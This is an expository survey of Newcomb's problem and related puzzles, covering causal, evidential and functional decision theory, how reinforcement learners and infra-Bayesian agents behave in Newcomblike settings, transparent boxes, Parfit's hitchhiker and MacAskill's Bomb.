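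Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, adapt a 1954 example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He does this for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to continue. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each click, which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. A causal decision theorist should save the tuppence unless clicking influences what was put in the envelope.

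To tell whether it does, she needs a criterion for causation. She might insist that causes never come after their effects, but then she has to explain why a rule about time should decide what is worth tuppence. Or she might count something as a cause if it is rational to use it as a means. But then she would have to know whether clicking is rational before she could apply her theory, so the theory could not help her decide.

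An experiment could resolve her difficulty in many cases. The man could toss a coin before each envelope and click only on heads. If bills turned up only after tails, no quirk of his psychology could explain both the clicks and the missing bills, and few causal decision theorists would begrudge the tuppence. This test doesn't depend on the order of events or on a prior verdict about what is rational. Price and Liu expect, however, that for any such criterion someone could imagine a reliable and apparently useful correlation that fails to meet it. Schmidt's dwarfs nearly provide one, because they would foresee the coin toss too, so the test cannot distinguish their forecasting from influence.

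Price had earlier proposed treating Newcomb problems as cases in which "causation is strange", where one-boxing is right in the most supernatural versions and two-boxing is right in realistic ones. He argues partly from Lewis's view that people should normally match their confidence in an event to its known chance, unless they have direct evidence of the outcome, for instance from a crystal ball. Price finds it inconsistent to let a crystal ball override the chances while refusing to let the Predictor's record override ordinary assumptions about causes. A two-boxer can answer that the crystal ball changes what she believes about the outcome, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers share the same beliefs and disagree about how to act on them.

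### A predictor who may not have moved yet

Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) makes the timing of the forecast uncertain. The Predictor may have already filled the box, or it may wait to see what the agent takes and fill the box accordingly. It moves first in about half of such cases. A causal decision theorist who knew only this would assign a probability of 0.5 to her choice influencing the box's contents, and would value one-boxing at $499,000 more than two-boxing.

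But there is also a Metapredictor, with an excellent record of forecasting both the Predictor and the agent. It tells her that either she will take both boxes and the Predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the Predictor has already moved. An evidential decision theorist still takes one box and expects a million. A causal decision theorist who plans to take both boxes should conclude that her choice will determine what is in the opaque box, and so should take one. If she then plans to take one, she should conclude that the box is already full or empty, and so should take both. According to Bostrom, she keeps switching between the two plans forever.

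Her deliberation can settle if she has degrees of confidence about what she will do, as a short calculation (not Bostrom's) shows. Suppose she fully trusts the Metapredictor and has probability p of taking one box. Her probability that the Predictor has yet to move is then 1 − p, so one-boxing looks better as long as 1 − p is greater than K/M, or p is less than 0.999. If she keeps shifting her confidence towards whichever act looks better, she will end up 99.9% sure of taking one box, and the two acts will look equally good. The probability of influence here depends on what she expects to do herself, whereas in the earlier cases she could estimate it from other people's games.

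### Which of two games?

Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's problem leaves out information because it could describe either of two games. In the game played by their one-boxer, Fearful, the agent sets the probability of each choice, and the Predictor sets how likely each forecast is given that choice. In the game played by their two-boxer, Realist, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the agent sets the probability of each choice, which is the same whatever the forecast. One-boxing is best in Fearful's game, and two-boxing is best in Realist's.

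An agent cannot play both games at once. Suppose the Predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and the agent is equally likely to make either choice. She will then take one box 90% of the time when the Predictor forecasts one-boxing, and 10% of the time when it forecasts two-boxing. In Realist's game, these two probabilities must be equal. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless she is certain to make one of the choices. Wolpert and Benford therefore call the Predictor's perfection "a red herring".

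Their mathematics does not involve time, so they also imagine the Predictor making its "prediction" after the choice, perhaps by observing it. Fearful now worries that the Predictor will see what she does. Realist assumes she can hide her choice completely, so the Predictor can only guess.

Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the Predictor's skill, which two-boxers don't need to deny. Neal adds that Lewis's version of CDT already allows for that skill, because it uses the agent's unconditional probabilities for the dependency hypotheses.

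Neal is right, and the reversed story shows that Wolpert and Benford's analysis is missing causality. They say they can do without the notion, but they grant in a footnote that, in the language of causal diagrams, the choice influences the forecast in Fearful's game. So Fearful is in effect playing against the accomplice, and Realist against a guesser. An agent who does not know which game she is in can assign a probability to Fearful's game and take one box if it exceeds K/M (assuming that a Predictor in that game never errs). If her choice is no evidence about which game it is, evidential and causal decision theorists agree on this. They disagree about an honest forecaster with real skill, which neither game includes.

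### Is the choice already determined?

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes that an agent's uncertainty about how the world works determines how far she should follow CDT and how far EDT. It starts from a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. An agent who is certain of determinism must either raise her arm or keep it down. If yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature determined that she would keep it down, raising it pays $10 and keeping it down pays $1. Otherwise, raising it costs $1 and keeping it down costs $10. She cannot influence the past or the laws, and raising her arm is $9 better in either case, so a standard causal decision theorist raises it. But if she raises it, the past and the laws did not determine that she would keep it down, so she is certain to lose $1. She would have been certain to win $1 by keeping it down.

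Kment concludes that an agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision does not affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. For an act A, let w be the probability that the unaffected facts determine what she does, given that they leave A possible. The value of A is then

U(A) = w × (evidential value of A) + (1 − w) × (causal value of A),

where she works out the evidential value on the assumption that those facts determine her act, and the causal value on the assumption that they don't. If she is sure that her choice is undetermined, she follows CDT and takes both boxes. If she is sure that it is determined, she follows EDT and takes one, even from a Predictor that sometimes errs.

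In Kment's example, the agent is 99% confident in the forecast and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 if her choice is determined, compared with $500,000 and $501,000 if it isn't, so she prefers one-boxing when w is greater than 1/980. If she keeps the same probabilities for the box and the forecast on either assumption, she only needs to give determinism a probability of about 1/490 to prefer one-boxing. Few people give determinism a lower probability than that, so most would take one box by this rule.

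One objection is that the theory's advice changes too abruptly when the agent becomes certain of determinism. If she is certain that the past and the laws leave a 99.99% chance of her doing whatever she does, then on Kment's theory she should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that they leave no chance of anything else, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing. Kment replies that the change is abrupt because her probabilities change abruptly. As long as both acts are possible, she learns nothing about the box by assuming that one-boxing is possible. Under determinism, only the act she will actually perform is possible, so she can infer from the same assumption that she will take one box and that it is probably full.

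This explains the jump, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks a difference of one in 10,000 in how far the past fixes her choice shouldn't decide the matter. For an agent who is merely unsure about determinism, the values change gradually with her confidence in it. What the Predictor tells her about its methods could also affect that confidence. Forecasts calculated from the motion of particles, as in Schmidt's story, would be strong evidence for determinism, while forecasts based on library records would be hardly any evidence.

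The theory faces a more serious objection outside Newcomb's problem. Someone who is certain of determinism believes that the past and the laws fix everything she does, so by Kment's rule she should follow EDT in every decision. Suppose Nozick's man with the uncertain father were a convinced determinist, and knew nothing about himself that screened off his choice from his paternity. He would have to treat an academic career as evidence that he would die early, and might take up baseball to avoid an early death. Nozick thought that reasoning wild, and it is hard to see why a belief about physics should make it sensible.

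## What do agents learn from repeated play?

An agent who plays against the same Predictor many times can find out which choice pays better by trying both. She doesn't need other players' results or a theory of how the Predictor works. The simplest method is to follow the law of effect, which means doing whatever has worked well in similar situations.

### Repeating what has paid best

Suppose a learner keeps a running average of what each choice has paid, usually takes the choice with the higher average, and occasionally tries the other. If the Predictor is right in a share r1 of the learner's one-boxing rounds and a share r2 of its two-boxing rounds, the averages approach the evidential values of the two choices, so the learner settles on one box when r1 + r2 is greater than 1 + K/M. It needs no prior and no belief about whether its choice affects the box. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what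 has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, calls the general result trivial to prove, but notes that people often find this description of EDT surprising. The result also answers a worry that decision theories are untestable, because anyone can record which choices high rewards have followed, even though nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

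*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an early experiment in which SARSA, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, played a version of Newcomb's problem about a robot and repairs. SARSA learned to make the choice with the higher expected utility.

Learning from payoffs alone can be slow. Suppose the learner wants the gap between its average payoffs from one-boxing and two-boxing to be twice the standard error. At the usual stakes, it needs a few plays of each choice if the Predictor's accuracy is 0.9, about 50 if it is 0.6, about 5,500 if it is 0.51, and about two million if it is 0.501. The last figure is so large because one-boxing is then only $1,000 better on average, while the payoffs vary by around $1 million.

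In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards by trial and error) will converge to one-boxing if it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The learner comes to treat one-boxing as a cause of the money being there, whether or not it physically is. Kosoy's claim is right if the Predictor forecasts each act, but not if it forecasts how likely the agent is to one-box.

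### Forecasting the odds instead of the act

Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners that choose acts at random. A learner's policy gives the probability of each act and changes as it learns. In their version of Newcomb's problem, M is 10 and K is 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the Predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The Predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which act the agent will draw.

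| Probability p of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 (if it ever tried) | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 (if it ever tried) | 5 | 5 |

In every row, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, so a learner that compares the two acts will two-box more often. The Predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers the average payoff of both acts, but two-boxing still pays more. The learner ends up always two-boxing and earning 5 per round, when it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

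Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no act is better than the ones the agent actually takes. Always two-boxing is strongly ratifiable, but always one-boxing is not, because an agent known to one-box would get 15 by taking both boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one, provided that the learner increasingly takes only the acts it estimates to be best and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If it converged to any other policy, it would eventually estimate another act to be better and switch. Standard algorithms, including SARSA, meet the condition on accurate estimates as long as they never stop exploring, their learning rates are suitable, and the payoffs change smoothly with the policy.

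A ratifiable policy is sometimes the best one available. In Death in Damascus, a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to whichever city he expects to find her in. If Death knows only the probabilities with which she chooses, her best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. Many learners still cannot settle on it. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the act that looks best and explores with a small probability, so it never mixes evenly, and its estimate of which city is safer keeps changing.

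The Predictor in the table can have a high hit rate even though the agent's act is no evidence of whether the box is full, as with the randomising players discussed earlier. If she one-boxes 99% of the time, its forecasts match her acts in about 98% of rounds, but the box is full just as often when she takes both as when she takes one. An evidential decision theorist who relied on the records of people who always one-box or always two-box would take one box, while a learner who compared how often the box was full after each of her own acts would take both.

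The forum post *How to formalize predictors* lists three things that a Predictor might learn about an agent who tosses a fair coin: that her odds are 50:50, the result of a separate toss with the same odds, or the result of her own toss. Its author prefers the separate toss, which is in effect what Bell and colleagues use. To foresee the agent's own toss, a Predictor would have to forecast every source of randomness she might use. If the Predictor knows her exact odds, she may have no best policy. Suppose it fills the box unless she is certain to two-box. At the usual stakes, she then expects $1,000,999 if she one-boxes with probability 0.001. Any smaller nonzero probability gives her slightly more, but zero gives her only $1,000.

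In most statements of Newcomb's problem, the Predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues grant that this version is an ordinary learning problem, but they think their own version, in which the Predictor forecasts the probability of each act, is more realistic for AI systems. An AI system can act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

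The learner in the table could still do better if it recorded the average payoff of each policy. If it followed one policy for a long stretch, noted the average, and then tried another, it would find that always one-boxing pays 10 and always two-boxing pays 5, and it would go back to one-boxing. Bell and colleagues explain that in earlier work, including Oesterheld's, the learner attaches values to whatever it chooses, whereas their own learners choose policies but attach values to acts. Both results can therefore be true, and the advice to "do what has worked well" is incomplete unless it specifies whether "what" is an act or a policy.

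### What a settled agent never sees

An agent that always takes one box learns r1 but never observes r2. Suppose it has found the box full in 95% of many rounds. Two explanations fit this record equally well. The Predictor may be skilled, and right about 95% of two-boxers too, or the box may be full 95% of the time whatever the agent does. In the second case, the agent has been giving up $1,000 a round for nothing.

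An agent that has always taken one box could test whether the Predictor is skilled by taking both boxes once. If the Predictor is skilled, the experiment costs $899,000 on average, and otherwise it gains $1,000. If the agent thinks the two explanations are equally likely, the expected cost is $449,000. Even if one trial settled the question, the agent would need about 900 further rounds to earn this back. An agent that has always taken both boxes is in a much better position to experiment, because leaving the $1,000 once costs only $1,000 and might reveal a way to make nearly a million every round.

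Other people's records can fill this gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that EDT requires only observed correlations, which one could estimate by watching similar agents face the same problem.

A learner can even benefit from not knowing what another act would yield. Bell and colleagues show that a learner that stops exploring has to meet only the weaker condition that all the acts it continues to take are equally good. An agent that takes only one act meets this condition automatically. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that happened to stop exploring while one-boxing could go on earning 10 per round, because it would never find out that two-boxing yields 15.

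An experiment can also give the wrong answer if the Predictor doesn't know about it. An agent that normally one-boxes but takes both boxes on a few randomly chosen days will find a full box on most of those days, but the box will be empty once two-boxing becomes its habit. Bell and colleagues give a more practical example. A self-driving car is randomly set each day to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. The results favour careful driving. But if every car of that type then drives carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it, and trips take much longer than the experiment suggested.

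### Reputation

Repetition can also change the problem. If the Predictor learns from the agent's past choices, each choice affects what the opaque box contains in later rounds, so a causal decision theorist has a causal reason to leave the $1,000.

A simple example shows how strong this reason is. Suppose the Predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round, and suppose there is a probability δ that another round will follow. One-boxing now costs her K and raises the expected contents of the next box by δM. She should one-box if

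δ > K/M,

so at the usual stakes a chance of more than one in a thousand that the game will continue is enough. If she knows which round is the last, she takes one box until then and both boxes at the end.

Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses repeated play to explain why both choices seem attractive. David Lewis had shown that one can model Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one-boxing corresponds to cooperating. Cooperation makes sense if the players expect to meet an indefinite number of times, but not if they meet once. According to Schmidt-Petri, Nozick's story can be read either way, so readers who imagine a series of games favour one box and readers who imagine a single game favour both. The Predictor's success would not be surprising either, since two payoff-maximising players in symmetric positions will behave alike.

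Nozick's being has often predicted the agent's choices correctly before, which suggests earlier rounds. But the diagnosis can't explain the whole dispute, because evidential decision theorists still take one box when they know they will never play again. The symmetry argument also works only if the Predictor has payoffs of its own, and Nozick's story gives it none.

A Predictor that thinks ahead makes reputation less useful. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, the researcher Abram Demski points out that such a Predictor can see that the agent will take both boxes in a last round, and so will leave the opaque box empty. The agent then has nothing to gain from one-boxing in the round before, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Replying to a related case, in which the agent values a future million less than $1,000 today, Kosoy says the agent should take both boxes because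 it prefers the short-term gain. Demski disagrees because, if the Predictor can study the agent before the first round, an agent disposed to one-box would earn more in that round too, so impatience does not justify two-boxing. This is the old disagreement about whether to judge acts or dispositions, and repeated play has not resolved it.

Studying learning without reputation requires removing either the agent's interest in later rounds or the Predictor's memory of earlier ones. Bell and colleagues normally remove the agent's interest in later rounds by using one-step problems, where the learner estimates only the current payoff. Their learners' two-boxing is therefore not a failure to think about the future.

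### Judging hypotheses by their worst case

The learners described so far do not model the Predictor. A Bayesian learner would, but the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the learner's initial hypotheses to include the truth or something very close to it. This condition is hard to meet when the world contains a Predictor at least as complicated as the learner. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as an alternative. In this framework, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the members of the set, so it can leave open anything that the agent cannot model. The agent values each policy at its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest such value.

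In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb (2025) models an agent that repeatedly meets a perfect Predictor. The model leaves open which policy the Predictor has forecast. It treats acting against the forecast as a logical contradiction, so that branch contributes nothing to the expected loss. On Gelb's scale, a two-boxer's worst-case loss is therefore 1, which occurs when the Predictor foresaw two-boxing, while a one-boxer's is 0. Gelb concludes that a learner with this model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing to have low regret, where regret is the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned.

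This doesn't show that a learner would discover the Predictor's skill without help, because someone has to include the model among the learner's hypotheses, and the model already rules out wrong forecasts. The learner can find out, by acting on the model, whether it earns as much as the model guarantees.

The framework differs more clearly from the law of effect in a case called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay him. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An owner who always refuses loses $10,000 a round on average. An owner who always pays loses $10,990, because she also gets the letter and pays $1,000 whenever there are no termites.

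A learner that compares outcomes after each letter loses $1,000 when it pays and $1,000,000 when it refuses, so it learns to pay. EDT also recommends paying. But if the blackmailer knows only the owner's odds of paying, the owner's choice is no evidence about termites once the letter has arrived, and the learner finds that refusing saves $1,000. A predictor that forecasts only the odds therefore helps the simple learner here, although in Newcomb's problem it costs the learner the million.

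Gelb's infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay even when the blackmailer foresees its choice. Kosoy had explained why in 2019, with two incomplete hypotheses. Under the first, termites come 1% of the time whatever the owner does, so refusing limits her average loss to $10,000. Under the second, paying after a letter prevents termites. This fits everything she has seen, but it doesn't specify how often letters arrive. In the worst case, no letters arrive and the termites come every time, so the second hypothesis guarantees her very little. She therefore acts on the first and refuses to pay.

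Gelb's agent also pays in repeated counterfactual mugging. Kosoy was more doubtful about this problem in 2019, because it was unclear how an agent could learn from observation that a payout depends on what it would have done in a situation that did not occur. A learner that compared whole policies over many rounds could notice that payers average $4,950 more per round than refusers, but if it compared only what happened after each request, it would find that paying costs $100 and brings nothing.

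### The 2026 experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple one-step problems. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The Predictor read the agent's probability p of one-boxing and, with accuracy R, forecast one-boxing with probability

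p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R).

A perfect Predictor thus forecasts one-boxing with probability p, and a guesser does so half the time. The agent's expected payoff is ten times the overall probability of a one-boxing forecast, plus 1 − p for the dollar it gets when it takes both boxes. Raising p increases the payoff when 10 × (2R − 1) is more than 1, that is, when R is above 0.55, which is also the evidential threshold for these prizes. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently took both boxes when R was below 0.55 and one box when it was above.

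Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy in advance, so this experiment did not test whether an agent can learn a Predictor's reliability. They write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". With the accuracy known, each policy has a single expected payoff, so the worst-case rule made no difference either. The agent one-boxed because it compared policies, which Bell and colleagues' learners did not do. Aryal and colleagues report that it outperformed classical decision theories, but they also say an evidential agent would one-box here. They object that the evidential agent would do so for the wrong reason and could go wrong in similar problems.

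A further calculation, which is not theirs, suggests that an agent who followed the worst-case rule and knew only a range for R would take one box if the whole range were above 0.55 and both boxes if it were all below. If the range included values on both sides of 0.55, the agent would toss a fair coin. The Predictor would then forecast one-boxing half the time whatever its accuracy, so the agent would be guaranteed an average of $5.50. A Bayesian who thought every accuracy between 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely would instead take one box and expect $7, but would average only $5 if the Predictor turned out to be guessing.

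Aryal and colleagues did test learning in a separate experiment, which had no Predictor. The agent chose repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. One arm gave a point 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and judged each arm by how it would do in the worse of the two kinds of world.

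| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one in mostly risky worlds when its prior was accurate. When its prior was badly wrong, it kept pulling the trapped arm, because the observation that would have corrected it was the catastrophe. Exploring by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's posterior barely helped, and the rate was still 64.5%.

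The infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its score in mostly safe worlds. At 0.4 points per pull, a regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm about 99 times. Aryal and colleagues had also included the right kind of trap among the agent's hypotheses. An agent facing an unfamiliar Predictor might lack that advantage, and a worst-case rule doesn't protect against a danger that the agent's hypotheses leave out.

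Other work addresses how an agent could learn which possibilities to guard against. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among several arms, each with its own unknown set of probability distributions. An adversary picks a distribution from the set in every round. For some families of such sets, Kosoy gives a learning algorithm and proves a limit on its regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the same kind of learner and notes that its target is easier than the usual one, because the learner only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. In the $10 game, if the true hypothesis was that R lies between 0.5 and 0.9, an agent would meet this target by averaging $5.50, even if the Predictor's accuracy was always 0.9 and one-boxing would have averaged $9.

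## What if you can see what is in the boxes?

If both boxes are transparent, the agent knows the Predictor's forecast before she chooses. Neal does not count this as Newcomb's problem, in which players may know everything about the setup except the forecast. In the transparent version, the Predictor forecasts how she would respond to two full boxes. Whether a full box is evidence of the Predictor's skill therefore depends on her own disposition, because the forecast was right if she would leave the $1,000 and wrong if she would take both boxes.

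### Choosing a rule before looking

Suppose she settles on a policy before she looks. Let R be the probability that the Predictor correctly forecasts her response to a full box, whatever that response is. Her four policies are then worth the following:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected value | With R = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | RM + (1 − R)K | $990,010 |
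| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | RM | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | (1 − R)M + K | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | (1 − R)(M + K) | $10,010 |

The forecast concerns only her response to a full box, so she may as well take the $1,000 when the box is empty. That leaves the first and third policies. Leaving the $1,000 in front of a full box is better when

RM + (1 − R)K > (1 − R)M + K,

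which simplifies to

R > M/(2M − K).

At the usual stakes this threshold is about 0.50025, half as far above 0.5 as the evidential threshold of 0.5005 for an opaque box. It is lower because she gives up the $1,000 only when the box is full, and a Predictor barely better than chance fills it only about half the time. If M is ten times K, the threshold is 0.526, compared with 0.55 for an opaque box.

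She doesn't have to know R. If she thinks the Predictor is either 99% accurate or tossing a coin, leaving the $1,000 is the better policy as long as she gives 99% accuracy a probability of at least one in 1,960. An evidential decision theorist facing an opaque box would need to give it at least one in 980 to prefer leaving the $1,000.

### Choosing after looking

A follower of CDT or EDT takes both boxes once she can see the million, because that pays $1,000 more. The evidential threshold implies the same choice. Given a full box, the forecast is certainly right if she leaves the $1,000 and certainly wrong if she takes it, so r1 is 1 and r2 is 0. Their sum is 1, which is less than 1 + K/M however reliable the Predictor was beforehand.

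Taking both boxes is still evidence about the Predictor's reliability. Suppose she started with even odds between a 99% accurate Predictor and a coin-tosser, and knows that she always takes both. A full box is then a miss, and like any other miss it cuts the odds that the Predictor is accurate to 1 to 50. But this is bad news only about the Predictor, because she already has the million.

An evidential decision theorist would therefore rather not look, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would even pay for a blindfold. If the Predictor foresees the blindfold and forecasts what she will do while wearing it, she is back in the original problem, where she expects $990,000 from one-boxing if the Predictor is 99% accurate. If she looks, she expects $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to see. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because economists usually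 hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 even when she sees that the other box is full. If her decision procedure output "both" in response to a full box, the Predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for an accuracy of 99% and get $990,010 and $11,000, the values of the first and third policies in the table.

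Many people find this absurd but think that the rescued hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the money in the box is more vivid than the rescue, or that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust, since the two problems have the same structure. But a causal decision theorist can also count a debt to a rescuer as a reason to pay. If keeping her word matters to the hitchhiker, her net loss from paying is less than $1,000, and the two problems are no longer the same.

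### A driver who misreads faces

The driver in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose being left in the desert is worth zero and being rescued is worth M. If the driver is right about the traveller with probability R, a traveller who would pay K expects R(M − K), and one who would refuse expects (1 − R)M. Paying is the better policy when R exceeds M/(2M − K), the same threshold as with the transparent boxes. At 99% accuracy, with M at $1,000,000 and K at $1,000, a payer expects $989,010 and a refuser $10,000.

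A driver who knows how desperate the traveller is could ask for far more than a thousandth of what her life is worth to her. If the price is half of what her life is worth to her, paying is the better policy only if the driver is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the price is nine-tenths, the driver must be right more than 91% of the time.

The driver may also be better at recognising one kind of traveller than the other. Suppose she rescues a share a of those who would pay and a share b of those who would refuse. Paying is then better when

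a/b > M/(M − K),

so what counts is the ratio of the two rates. Imagine a very wary driver who stops for two payers in 10,000 and one refuser in 10,000. Nearly everyone dies, but a payer's prospects are worth about $200 and a refuser's $100. The same small difference in rates would not justify one-boxing with an opaque box, because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 even when the box is empty. The traveller hands over money only if the driver has saved her.

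None of this persuades a follower of CDT or EDT who has reached town. Whether it persuades a follower of FDT depends on what the driver sees in her face. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) raises this problem for Newcomb's Predictor. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a Predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they come from. It would not run or represent anyone's decision procedure, so it seems a follower of FDT should treat its success as a mere correlation and take both boxes.

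The driver could likewise be right 99% of the time for either of two reasons. Perhaps travellers work out in the desert what they would do in town, and their faces show the answer. Then a traveller's face depends on her decision procedure, so a follower of FDT pays. Or perhaps the driver trusts people with wide, honest-looking eyes, who happen to pay more often than others. Then the traveller's eyes are the same whatever she decides, so a follower of FDT refuses to pay.

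MacAskill thinks that FDT loses much of its appeal if its advice depends on this, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to rest on how the Predictor works. He adds that there is no sharp line between a Predictor and a mere regularity, so a tiny physical change could reverse FDT's advice. An agent who is unsure which of the two she faces has some protection from such reversals. Suppose she gives probability w to the driver reading decisions with 99% accuracy, and otherwise expects the driver to go by her face regardless of what she would do. By the same calculation, paying is the better policy whenever w is above about one in 980. Small changes in her beliefs about the driver will therefore seldom change which policy is better, though she still needs an account of what it means for a face to depend on a procedure.

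### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on people who are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He asked how such people should play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always defects, while a constrained maximiser defects unless she thinks the other player is similarly disposed. If people read one another well enough, constrained maximisers do better, and Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become one and then to act as one.

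A small model can illustrate how well they must read one another. Let mutual cooperation pay 2, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 3 and being exploited 0. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind with probability q, and gets nothing. If constrained maximisers make up a share r of the population, they do better on average when

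p/q > 1 + 1/r.

They need to recognise one another more than three times as often as they are fooled by an impostor when they are half the population, and more than 11 times as often when they are a tenth of it. The hitchhiker can manage with a driver who is a much worse judge of character, because it is the driver who loses out by trusting the wrong person.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, developed Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation of this kind and examined the limits on how translucent people can be. Franssen still found the argument defective, because it arguably applies only to one person joining a population of simple rule-followers, who do not choose rationally themselves. The small model has the same weakness, since it holds r fixed while one person decides.

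A different objection applies to the hitchhiker. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves second. By then the other player has already cooperated because of her disposition to cooperate, so by the same reasoning that led her to adopt it, she should now drop it if she can. Gauthier might mean that she can't, because the disposition is a permanent mechanism that forces her to cooperate. In that case, MacIntosh argues, she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally. Or he might mean that she has acquired a new preference for cooperating with people like herself. Then she most wants to cooperate, and nothing constrains her. MacIntosh prefers this second reading. If a traveller's preferences had changed in this way, paying in town would be rational according to every decision theory, so her case could not show that FDT is better than the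 others.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use Gauthier's word "translucent" in a slightly different sense. Their players believe that others may detect a change of strategy. For example, someone who switches to defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma may fear that the other player will sense her guilt. With this assumption, they recover many of the patterns of cooperation found in experiments. A causal decision theorist can accept such reasoning, because the guilt would influence the other player. It could give the hitchhiker a reason to be sincere in the desert, but it gives her no reason to pay in town, where the driver has nothing left to decide.

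### The bomb

In the cases so far, acting on the better policy costs the agent $1,000. In MacAskill's Bomb, it would kill her. She must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and she has to pay $100 to take it. Left is free but contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead Predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if it forecast that she would take Right. The Predictor left a note explaining that it had forecast Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. It makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. She is the last person in the universe and no one will ever predict her again, so her reputation doesn't matter.

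Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left, even though she can see the bomb. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "Left", it also did so in the simulation, so there is no bomb and she saves $100.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act, she should choose the act with the highest utility. In this case, the agent has no uncertainty for a theory of expected utility to handle, and one of her options is to burn to death. He considers this advice much less plausible than even the worst advice CDT or EDT gives. One reply is that nobody should be completely certain of anything, but he answers that the principle could be restated for people who are nearly certain.

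Defenders of FDT answer that a person who takes Left will almost never see the bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) grants that paying $100 would save her life in the situation MacAskill describes. But someone with her disposition finds Left empty, and keeps both her life and her money, in all except one of a trillion trillion cases. The essay quotes a commenter who compares the objection to judging air travel by the people whose plane crashed.

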